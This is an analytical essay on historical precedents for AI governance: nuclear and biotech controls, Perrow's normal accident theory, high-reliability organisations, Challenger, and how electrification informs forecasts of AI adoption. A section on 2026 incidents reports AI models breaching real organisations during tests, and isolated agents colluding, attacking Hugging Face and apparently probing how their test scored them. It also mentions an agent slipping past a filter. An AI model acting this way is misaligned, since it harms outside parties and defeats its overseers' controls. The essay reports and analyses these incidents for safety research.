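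This rule doesn't depend on how the cases turned out, and it suits a study that checks other people's proposals. It can't show what usually works, though, because people tend to propose precedents that are famous or that suit them. Vermeer does report failures as well as successes. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. On the other hand, an American programme to share peaceful nuclear technology probably helped weapons spread, though it also led to many of the controls that now limit them.

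Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This leaves out harm that occurs because the rules were too weak or didn't exist. From 1966, for instance, American law required cigarette companies to print a mild health warning, and companies that did so could go on selling a deadly product without breaching that law.

Vermeer concludes that different kinds of AI may suit different precedents. If AI is very dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like nuclear controls might work. If it poses little risk, it could be governed like the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better model. Vermeer uses his fourth case, encryption policy, as a warning and advises caution about copying it. But the other three fit such different futures that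 a government can't use them to decide which one to prepare for, and he advises policymakers to watch how AI develops.

Asilomar only weakly supports his suggestion about genetic engineering. Recombinant DNA was easy to make but not very dangerous, so the 1970s rules never had to control something both easy to make and very dangerous. The NIH could also enforce the rules by withholding grants, and no single funder has that power over the leading AI companies.

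Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024. They tell three histories at length:

- The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and many of the weaknesses it exposed were never fixed.
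- Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they told the public that the science was uncertain.
- Oil companies forecast global warming quite accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s, and they too emphasised uncertainty in public.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act early, make companies disclose what they know about risks, and have independent experts check what the companies say. They say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies or will follow the same path.

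The tobacco history shows that companies can hide evidence of harm for decades, which is a good reason not to rely on them to volunteer it. It doesn't show how common such concealment is. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to open their files, but most companies never have to, so nobody knows how many others have been honest. The report has more direct evidence for its advice on disclosure. In a 2024 index of openness, the major AI developers scored an average of 31% for what they revealed about reducing risks. The case for disclosure would be nearly as strong if the tobacco history were wrong, so that history serves mainly as an illustration.

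The California report's selection rule favours its conclusion more than Vermeer's does. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which excludes cases where early rules would have made no difference. They also describe pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes, though more briefly. They note that a state can enforce such rules within its borders, while computing technologies cross them, which weakens these examples as precedents.

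A draft published in March 2025 received more than 60 responses. Some respondents objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco and oil companies, already publish safety reports. Others complained that the cases were mostly policy successes and left out the failures. The final version covers incentives and conflicts between state and federal rules in more detail, but it still includes no case in which regulation was too strict.

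Even the internet's history might count against acting early. Bommasani and colleagues grant that early design choices made a global network possible, but they don't consider whether stricter security would have slowed its growth. Nuclear power and Asilomar would have been harder tests of the case for acting early. American safety rules made nuclear plants much more expensive, and the biologists at Asilomar acted against a danger that hardly existed. The biologists' rules did much less lasting damage than the nuclear rules, partly because the NIH kept revising them. Comparing the two cases might have shown how to write early rules that are easy to undo, which would be useful to a state that has to regulate AI before it knows how large the danger is.

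## Industrial accidents and the theory of normal accidents

After an accident, engineers and regulators usually find out what failed and add a safeguard against it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some technologies this will never be enough to prevent accidents, partly because each new safeguard is another part that can fail. Writers on AI risk have borrowed his theory because it seems to imply that even a careful AI company would have serious accidents.

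### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory relies on two properties of a system. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. This tends to happen when one part does several jobs, or when operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. For example, a chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but a fault in the first stage can then cause an unexplained temperature change in the second.

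A system is *tightly coupled* if trouble in one part spreads quickly and people have little chance to stop it. Its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and a missing part has no substitute.

A system can have one property without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because its collapse may be impossible to stop but is easy to understand.

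When a system has both properties, two or three small failures can combine in a way the operators don't understand until the damage has spread. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. Such accidents are normal in the sense that they are inescapable, though rare, according to *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory. Far more accidents result from a single component failure that people could have prevented.

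Perrow also thinks that nobody can manage such a system well. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to improvise, but complexity requires giving discretion to the operators on the spot, because only they can make sense of an unusual combination of faults. An organisation can't easily do both. He concludes that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, society should redesign it, shrink it or give it up.

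### The accident that produced the theory

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant lost much of its cooling water. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed it as closed because the indicator displayed only the signal the valve had received. Two other valves were shut because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a routine test. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind.

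The operators then made things worse by doing what they had learned to do. Pressure was rising in one vessel and falling in the core, and no instrument directly measured the core's water level. The operators worried about overfilling that vessel, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than half the core melted before someone who had arrived about two hours into the accident realised what was wrong. Perrow counts four failures, including one in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself.

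Perrow built his theory to fit this accident, so the accident can't also test it. The theory would fit this accident even if it were wrong about every other plant.

Perrow made a forecast that could have tested his theory. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he wrote that American nuclear power had already had at least sixteen other serious accidents or near accidents, and that people should expect about sixteen more in the next five years. The plants would run for a combined total of about 400 years in that period, so he was predicting one event per 25 years of plant operation. If events happened independently at that rate, the chance of four or fewer in the five years would be about 1 in 2,500, so a count that low would have been strong evidence against him.

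The forecast's weak point is that it did not define "near accidents" in advance. Perrow mentions that power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. Five years would produce about 10,000 reports, and a determined reader could probably find sixteen alarming ones even if the industry was quite safe.

Three Mile Island may not even fit the theory. Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that it doesn't, and that management failures are enough to explain it. Perrow's own article contains some of the best evidence for this view. In September 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio made the same mistake with the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo about it, which other engineers took up and circulated within the company for months. The company didn't send the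 warning to every plant until after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after he wrote the memo.

Perrow answers that the industry receives far more warnings than anyone could act on, and that people can pick out the important one only afterwards. This has some support, because the new instructions turned out to be dangerous at another plant and the experts had to revise them again. But he also reports that three backup pumps had been out of service for two weeks, in breach of federal rules. In the encyclopedia entry he says that nobody does anything seriously wrong in the purest kind of system accident, so by that standard the accident that gave him the theory is a doubtful example of it.

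### Aviation and other awkward industries

Perrow charted dozens of industries by their complexity and coupling. If his theory is right, industries high on both should have more system accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) objects that the accident record doesn't fit this prediction. The chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Mining is lower on the chart but has killed many people.

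Some of this criticism is mistaken. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants, which have many accidents, as an example of the manufacturing that Perrow rated safe. But he lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, so their bad record fits his theory. He can also reply that most mining deaths come from accidents with a single cause, which his theory doesn't cover. Comparing total accident rates therefore doesn't test his theory. To test it, investigators who didn't know how he had classified each industry would have to sort its accidents by type.

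Perrow's placement of industries on his chart is a bigger problem. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He wrote that if air traffic control has few accidents, people assume it can't be very complex or tightly coupled and then look for evidence of that. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without examining new systems and using stricter concepts. The match between his chart and the accidents he studied is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

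He did consider aviation's good record. He says that most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled avoid disasters by becoming less so over time. Jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft in separate lanes with plenty of space between them, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake.

This could let Perrow explain away any industry's good record by saying that the industry must have become simpler. But Leveson and colleagues independently describe air traffic control as loosely coupled by design, and an engineer can measure the distance between planes without knowing how many have crashed. They propose classifying systems by such design features rather than classifying whole industries. Perrow's claim would then be that accidents become rarer when engineers simplify a system or build in slack. That claim is easier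 to test than the original and less pessimistic, and aviation seems to support it.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins makes the related complaint that Perrow's concepts are "ill-defined", which makes it unclear which accidents the theory covers. He says that it covers very few in any case. He also thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects, so he doesn't go as far as people who conclude from this criticism that nothing could refute it. But the vague concepts make any errors harder to show, because a defender can dispute whether a given accident was of the kind the theory covers.

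### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley instead studied organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few accidents, including air traffic control centres and two American aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and his colleagues later listed the habits they thought these organisations shared, such as worrying constantly about failure, distrusting simple explanations, and letting whoever knows most make the decision in a crisis.

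According to Scott Sagan, whose description appears in *High reliability organizations* (2019), high reliability theorists believe that a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses, which is more plausible than believing that people are perfectly rational. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) explains their answer to Perrow's problem about control. High reliability organisations set aims and assumptions centrally and train everyone in them, so that people lower down can safely decide for themselves. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

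The Berkeley researchers chose their cases by outcome, as someone listing disasters does, but they picked ones that had gone well. Leveson and colleagues point out that good habits in safe organisations may not be the reason they are safe, because dangerous organisations might have the same habits and nobody had checked. The carriers were also on peacetime exercises, so they could cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. The sailor's authority works because he can only make things safer, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a crowded airport may fly into the path of a plane taking off.

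La Porte and a colleague themselves reported that the organisations they studied knew almost everything about their technology, which had changed slowly. Their findings are therefore hard to apply to AI, because developers can't fully explain how their models work and replace those models every few months. An AI company could adopt all the practices of a carrier crew and still lack the knowledge that made them effective.

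By the early 1990s, Perrow and his opponents each had a theory and cases that suited it. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash shows that Perrow was right or the long decline in crashes shows that his opponents were.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other by studying the American nuclear arsenal, which seemed to have an excellent safety record. If reliable organisations were possible anywhere, they should have existed there. Leaders had every reason to put safety first because an accident could have been catastrophic. They also had plenty of money for backup systems and disciplined personnel they could train intensively and keep apart from civilian life.

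Sagan sided with Perrow even though the case he studied had seemed unfavorable to Perrow's theory. Someone trying to support the theory would have chosen chemical plants.

The absence of accidental explosions couldn't settle the question. Suppose one theory implied a 1% yearly chance of an accidental detonation and the other a chance of practically zero. Under the first theory, there would still be about a 55% chance of no detonation in 60 years. That record would therefore favour the second theory by less than 2 to 1, even though a 1% yearly risk would be frightening.

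Sagan spent years getting hold of classified documents to see how the organisations behaved. If the high-reliability theorists were right, the records should show backup systems catching errors, discipline keeping people within the rules, and commanders learning from their mistakes, whereas Perrow's theory predicted strange combinations of small failures, some caused by the safeguards themselves.

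He found many close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence of a military site for an intruder and shot at it. This set off alarms elsewhere, and the one that sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin wrongly signalled that war had begun. Pilots ran to their planes, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and they reported that a missile was heading for Florida.

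A 1968 crash near Thule, Greenland, fits Perrow's view of safeguards even better. The United States had a radar station there to warn of Soviet missiles. The air force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling overhead so that, if the station's communications failed, the crew could report whether it was still there. The bomber's cabin caught fire, the crew bailed out, and the plane crashed a few miles from the base. Had it hit the station and set off a bomb, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane that was supposed to check on it, just as they would have expected in a surprise attack.

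*Limits of safety*, Sagan's conference summary of the research, gives three reasons why such organisations can't be perfectly safe. Backup devices can share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people with their own interests to protect don't learn properly from accidents.

Leveson and colleagues say that Sagan's stories of close calls could show either how lucky the world was or how well defended the system was, since no bomb went off. Perrow had noted the same difficulty when he wrote in 1981 that after any accident, however serious, people can always say that only luck kept it from being worse. If defenders of his theory count every accident as support and every near miss as luck, no record could count as evidence against the theory.

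Sagan credits the common sense of individuals, chance, and people outside the organisation with stopping these events. Soviet pilots, for example, held their fire when an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. That favours Perrow, because the high-reliability theorists would have expected planned safeguards to stop most of them. The official on the runway is harder to classify, because his intervention may have been luck or the kind of alertness on the spot that those theorists praise. Sagan also selected events that nearly went wrong. American bombers flew some 20 million miles on alert around the time of the crisis without a reported accident, and it is unclear how many close calls one should expect in so much flying.

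La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had tested a theory nobody held. He said his group had described how some unusual organisations worked and had never claimed that others would become safe by copying them. This is a fair defence of his research, but if the Berkeley findings don't predict what happens when an organisation adopts the same habits, a company can't cite its adoption of them as a reason to trust it.

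Hopkins also argues that attempts to expand Perrow's theory with ideas about power and interest groups replace it instead. Sagan's third reason is about interests, and officers who cover up mistakes to protect their careers could do so in a simple organisation too. The bear and the Thule bomber are therefore better evidence for Perrow's theory than the cover-ups.

Sagan's test was still much better than another list of disasters, because he worked out what each side should expect and searched records that could have contradicted him. Others can dispute his reading of the same episodes. They can also accept his history but reject his advice. Craig does this in *Testing Organisation Man*, arguing that Sagan's proposals to modernise arsenals and discourage new nuclear powers may make a major nuclear war more likely.

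### Four explanations of *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that two rubber rings were supposed to seal in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold rubber might not seal properly. NASA managers challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and approved the launch.

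The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch thought they were following the rules. Gas had first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint had enough margin, and recommended flying again, and they did the same when the damage recurred. By 1986 it was officially an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something that their original design didn't allow, the normalisation of deviance. She had begun her research expecting to confirm something like the best-known account, in which managers under schedule pressure overrode engineers who knew better.

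The two accounts agree about the final evening but have different implications for the years before it. Vaughan found that engineers had mostly approved the earlier flights and that managers had followed procedures. If reckless managers were the cause, the records should instead show engineers objecting to those flights and managers breaking procedures to go ahead. There is some evidence against Vaughan's account, since Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a July 1985 memo that the joint could lead to deaths. But managers' recklessness doesn't explain why so many engineers approved flights for so long.

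Accident theorists can use the same launch in other ways. The second ring was a backup for the first. Leveson and colleagues say that this backup made the decision-makers overconfident, and that the first ring's failure led to the second's. Haavik adds that both rings depended on the weather. This supports Perrow's doubts about safeguards, although Perrow himself denies that *Challenger* was a system accident. He says that people made large mistakes and could have avoided the accident. A high-reliability theorist could agree, and add that NASA lacked good organisations' habit of deferring to the people who knew the joint best.

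*Challenger* is therefore weak evidence for any of these theories until someone examines the details on which they disagree, as Vaughan did. The choice of theory affects what an AI company should do. If managers silence engineers, the company could give its engineers the power to stop a release. If everyone has slowly grown used to a fault, that power won't help, because the engineers won't want to use it. The company would instead need outsiders to re-examine problems its staff have stopped worrying about.

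Vaughan's explanation also has a selection problem. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident, and every complicated machine has faults that people learn to live with, most of which never kill anyone. Perrow makes this point about accident investigations in general. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame those conditions, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident.

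### Normal accidents in AI

Matthijs Maas, who collects cases of technologies that were held back, applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper, *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. He argues that even AI systems with narrow uses are often opaque, closely connected to other systems, and used in competitive settings, so their errors can spread quickly and be hard to notice in time. He says this suggests that large, cascading errors are inevitable, and he uses the theory to propose ways to deploy AI more safely.

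This argument relies on a theory that hadn't established that accidents are inevitable. Airliners are also complicated, closely connected to other systems and run by competing companies, and a similar argument in 1950 would have predicted a much worse safety record than they now have. The paper's abstract mentions no industry with a good record, though an abstract has little room for one. The objection weakens Maas's use of the word "inevitable" more than it weakens the practical advice, because aviation became safer partly by changing the features that worried Perrow.

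Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, discussed accidents at more length with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Their chapter on organisations opens with *Challenger* and goes on to Chernobyl and an anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory. They cite Perrow for the claim that accidents are hard to avoid in complex systems, and illustrate it with Three Mile Island.

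Those examples don't suit the claim very well. Perrow developed the theory from Three Mile Island. He says that *Challenger* and Chernobyl were clearly avoidable results of big mistakes, so on his account they don't show that careful people will have accidents too. An AI company could conclude from these examples that it only has to be more careful than NASA was in 1986 to avoid an accident.

Unlike Miller's catalogue of precedents, the overview also considers organisations that have avoided catastrophe. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that some have run nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control safely, and they recommend the habits that the high-reliability researchers described. They can consistently draw on both theories if they mean that accidents will happen but a good organisation can keep them small. They would need more evidence that good organisation is enough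 to keep AI accidents small, because the organisations they admire understood their technology far better than AI developers understand theirs.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, evidence about serious accidents at AI companies came mostly from comparisons with other industries. In 2026 the companies disclosed accidents of their own. These accidents are direct evidence, so learning from them doesn't depend on an analogy such as the one between a reactor and a language model.

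Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Because the published explanation is mainly misconfiguration, the case looks like what Perrow would call a component failure. Perrow thought people could prevent such accidents, and his theory isn't needed to explain them.

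The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits Perrow's theory somewhat better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described it in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Perrow calls such hidden connections between parts that designers believed were separate "interactive complexity".

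His other property, tight coupling, is harder to find in the attack on Hugging Face. At Three Mile Island the operators had minutes to act. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, long enough for somebody watching the system to switch it off, but OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source only on 20 July. That suggests a failure of monitoring, which a company can fix, more than an accident that moved too fast to stop.

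Neither theory was designed for parts that look for a way round the safeguards. A backup that protects against random faults may be much less useful against a system that keeps trying until it finds a gap. Perrow also assumed that accidents begin when something fails. Leveson and colleagues reject this assumption, citing the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs sent out stray signals as they unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software took these for a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The design was wrong even though every part worked. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, so they too may have been doing roughly what their training had encouraged.

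The companies had at least some choice over which incidents to publish, so what happens after the repairs will be more informative. If misconfiguration is the whole explanation, incidents should become rare at companies that check their settings carefully. If Perrow is right about AI, those companies should keep having accidents, and investigators should keep finding new combinations of small faults, some involving the safeguards added after the previous accident. OpenAI's September incident, which came after the company had added protections, is slight evidence for Perrow's view, but the agent could just as well have got past the filter through an ordinary gap that nobody had closed.

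## Electrification and the claim that AI will spread slowly

If companies learn to prevent AI accidents mainly by having them, the harm depends heavily on how far AI has spread by the time they learn. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will spread slowly. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy like electricity or the internet, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

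Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the stages in their argument. Researchers invent methods, such as a new way of training a model. Companies turn the methods into products, which people and firms begin to use. Finally, organisations change their procedures and governments change their laws. In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The method is the large language model, and the product is a code editor built on it. Some people already use such editors to make simple apps, and eventually everyone might have software tailored to them.

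A model's abilities could improve quickly while a hospital's use of it hardly changes, because each stage from invention to widespread use has its own speed, and the later stages involve habits, contracts and rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. If so, regulators and firms can notice harms while few people are exposed to them.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that come with wide use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, before any customer had adopted them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress depends on feedback between research and real-world use, so a laboratory couldn't get that far alone. The history of electricity can't settle that dispute, because it is about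 how fast factories adopted a machine that couldn't improve itself.

### New motors on old shafts

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on work by the economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that computers had spread without making the economy noticeably more productive. David (1990) answered that people in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reports that American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Motors then took decades to replace steam and water power. The figures below combine Devine's with those in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999).

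| Year | Share of American factory power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Before electric motors, Devine writes, a steam engine turned steel shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines and up through holes to other floors, and fires spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

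The first motors replaced only the steam engine. In a textile mill, one large motor might turn the old shafts for more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some factories began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving barely reduced total costs.

The bigger gain came from putting a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. They could also build lighter factories, because the roof no longer had to support the shafts. An engineer who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 said that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

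These gains appeared in the national statistics after the First World War. According to David and Wright, manufacturing output had for about three decades grown less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

People usually attribute the delay to the need to redesign factories. David and Wright agree that redesign was important, but they give other reasons too. Owners had working factories built around shafts and would have lost money by scrapping them. Electricity from power stations became much cheaper only from about 1914 to 1917, and the investment boom of the 1920s then made it worthwhile to build new plants. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative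 to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour.

*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual plants in North Carolina, found that plants that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output compared with those that didn't. It links the delay to the need for better power transmission and financial markets. A mill owner without a nearby power line or a lender would have had to wait, even with a perfect plan for a new factory.

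### Why electricity?

Electrification became a famous example because it was slow. David used it to explain a delay, and outlets such as the BBC, in *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, have since retold the story. It is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a powerful technology must transform the economy soon after it works, but it doesn't show how often long delays occur.

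Steam was also slow to produce gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830 (IMF 2025), about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. This was partly because productivity growth in a small industry adds little to the whole economy. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy becomes 10% more productive in a year, the whole economy gains only 0.2%. This would cause a delay even if nobody had to redesign anything.

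In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, the economist Amar Bhidé offers a longer list of technologies that evolved gradually, including steam engines, aeroplanes, the internet, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines. But how slow a technology looks depends on when one starts counting, and almost every technology is slow if counted from the earliest research. Scientists worked on mRNA vaccines for decades, but most Americans had received one within a year of the first approval in December 2020.

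Even electrification, the standard example of slow adoption, can look fast. Devine calls it perhaps the "most rapid and complete transition in energy use". Other countries also moved faster than the United States. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that starts later can copy a worked-out design and avoid the pioneers' mistakes. The same might hold for firms using AI, since law firms that reorganise around it later can copy those that did so first.

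The internet spread faster still. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) reports that 2.2% of US residents used the internet in 1993 and 81% in 2012. That rise took nineteen years, while electric motors took thirty to go from under 5% to 78% of factory power. The comparison is rough, because a person who checks email once a week counts as an internet user, while a factory with one small motor added very little to the electric share.

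*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, uses a more systematic sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones faster. This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than the dynamo does, though it also suggests that a delay from 1900 overstates how long adoption would take today.

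Classing AI as a general-purpose technology (GPT) doesn't settle how fast it will spread either. In a 2008 paper, *Does Economic History Need GPTs?*, the economic historian Alexander Field asked whether the category is useful at all. He doubted that its criteria separate a few special inventions from the many others that made economies richer. David and Wright have a similar worry about one set of criteria, which requires wide scope for improvement, many uses, many products and strong links with other technologies. The economists who proposed it listed technologies from the waterwheel to lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright remark that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. The two technologies Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to, electricity and the internet, spread at quite different speeds.

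David and Wright also warn against using the dynamo as a forecast. They think its history supports the claim that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. But they deny that it shows a surge in productivity must follow, or that it can be used to infer anything about how fast computers will spread, because that speed depends on decisions that firms and governments haven't made yet. An estimate that AI will take decades to spread therefore needs evidence about AI.

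### Ding's two theories

Jeffrey Ding makes stronger use of industrial history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he examines how new technologies help one country overtake another economically. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, profiting early while it has few competitors. Ding argues that it rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through many ordinary industries, so the profits come later and depend on training large numbers of competent engineers.

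The two theories make different predictions about when the gains should appear, in which industries and in which country. Ding checks these predictions against three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain's early lead fits his theory because British industry as a whole learned to use iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy, and Ding gives much of the credit to its wide use of machine tools. In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. The usual theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't.

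Japan is the most useful of the three cases because it includes a failure. But three cases are very few, and Japan's stagnation after 1990 has other explanations, including a collapse in property and share prices.

Ding's result supports one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that a country gains more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. It is less informative about how long AI will take to spread, because he studies general-purpose technologies, a label economists tend to give to technologies whose benefits took a long time to arrive.

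### Software that does the work of adoption

Someone can accept everything historians say about the dynamo and still expect AI to spread quickly. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but sufficiently capable software could itself study how an office works, rewrite its procedures, move its records and train its staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems that could join a company like a new remote employee, and thought firms would adopt them much more easily than earlier systems, which required everyone else to change how they worked.

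This argument gives a reason why AI might differ from electricity, but it assumes that factories changed slowly because they lacked people who could work out a better design. The record suggests that this was mostly not the cause. By Devine's account, an engineer was recommending separate motors for groups of machines in 1891. By 1904 most observers expected that nearly all large machine tools would eventually have their own motors. The change still took until the 1920s, because the old factories worked, power was expensive and new buildings cost money. Even excellent advice from an AI in 1904 would have repeated what mill owners could already read in engineering journals.

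The reply is stronger for offices, where the equivalents of the old shafts are ageing databases, written procedures and staff habits. Replacing these is largely mental work, which the software would make much easier. Software can draft a new procedure for approving loans, but a bank still needs its regulator's permission to use it, and managers may resist a plan that abolishes their own departments. The software would therefore remove only some of the causes of delay, perhaps most of them in an unregulated software company but few in a hospital or a steelworks.

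AI might also have large effects before most firms adopt it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, classify generative AI both as a general-purpose technology and as an invention that makes research more efficient, as the compound microscope did. Relatively few organisations do advanced research, so AI could make research more efficient without being widely adopted. Baily and colleagues are still cautious about the economy as a whole, because people have historically taken a long time to integrate revolutionary technologies.

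Comparing old and new firms could test the reply. If old factories caused much of the delay in electrification, new ones should have electrified first, and some of Devine's early examples are new buildings. In 1897, a Connecticut bicycle company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts. If old systems are also what slows AI adoption, firms founded since 2023 should be far ahead of older competitors in the same business. If software can do the work of adoption, that gap should shrink as the software improves.

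The reply would lose support if AI agents could do a week of office work unaided and established firms still took as long to reorganise as they did with computers. Saying then that the agents weren't capable enough would be an ad hoc excuse.

### What the figures show so far

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their own view hard to refute in places. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call it "almost tautological", and add that opposing worldviews can each seem that way to those who hold them. They also tell readers who were won over by their disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, that they may not have understood the thesis. Rejecting such support is honest, but it means that an impressive model can't count against the thesis either. The timescale is the part that history could refute, and testing it requires measures of use and output.

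The easiest measure of AI adoption to find is the number of users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. No factory machine spread that fast, but a weekly user may make only one minor request a week. Narayanan notes in his slides that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The share of hours is the better measure, and it is much closer to the one David used, the share of factory power supplied by electricity.

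The share of American firms using AI also rose, from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures given in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*). One way to compare this with electric motors is to use the odds, the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't. When adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve towards 100%, the odds grow by a constant percentage each year.

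- motors, 1899 to 1929: from 5/95 to 78/22, a 67-fold rise in 30 years, or about 15% a year
- firms using AI: from 18/82 to 22/78, a rise of 28% in eight months, or about 46% a year

At 46% a year, the share of firms using AI would rise from 22% to 78% in about seven years. But that rate is based on only eight months of data, and a firm can say it uses AI when one employee has a chatbot. Many of these firms may have added AI without reorganizing their work, like the mill that put a motor on its old shafts.

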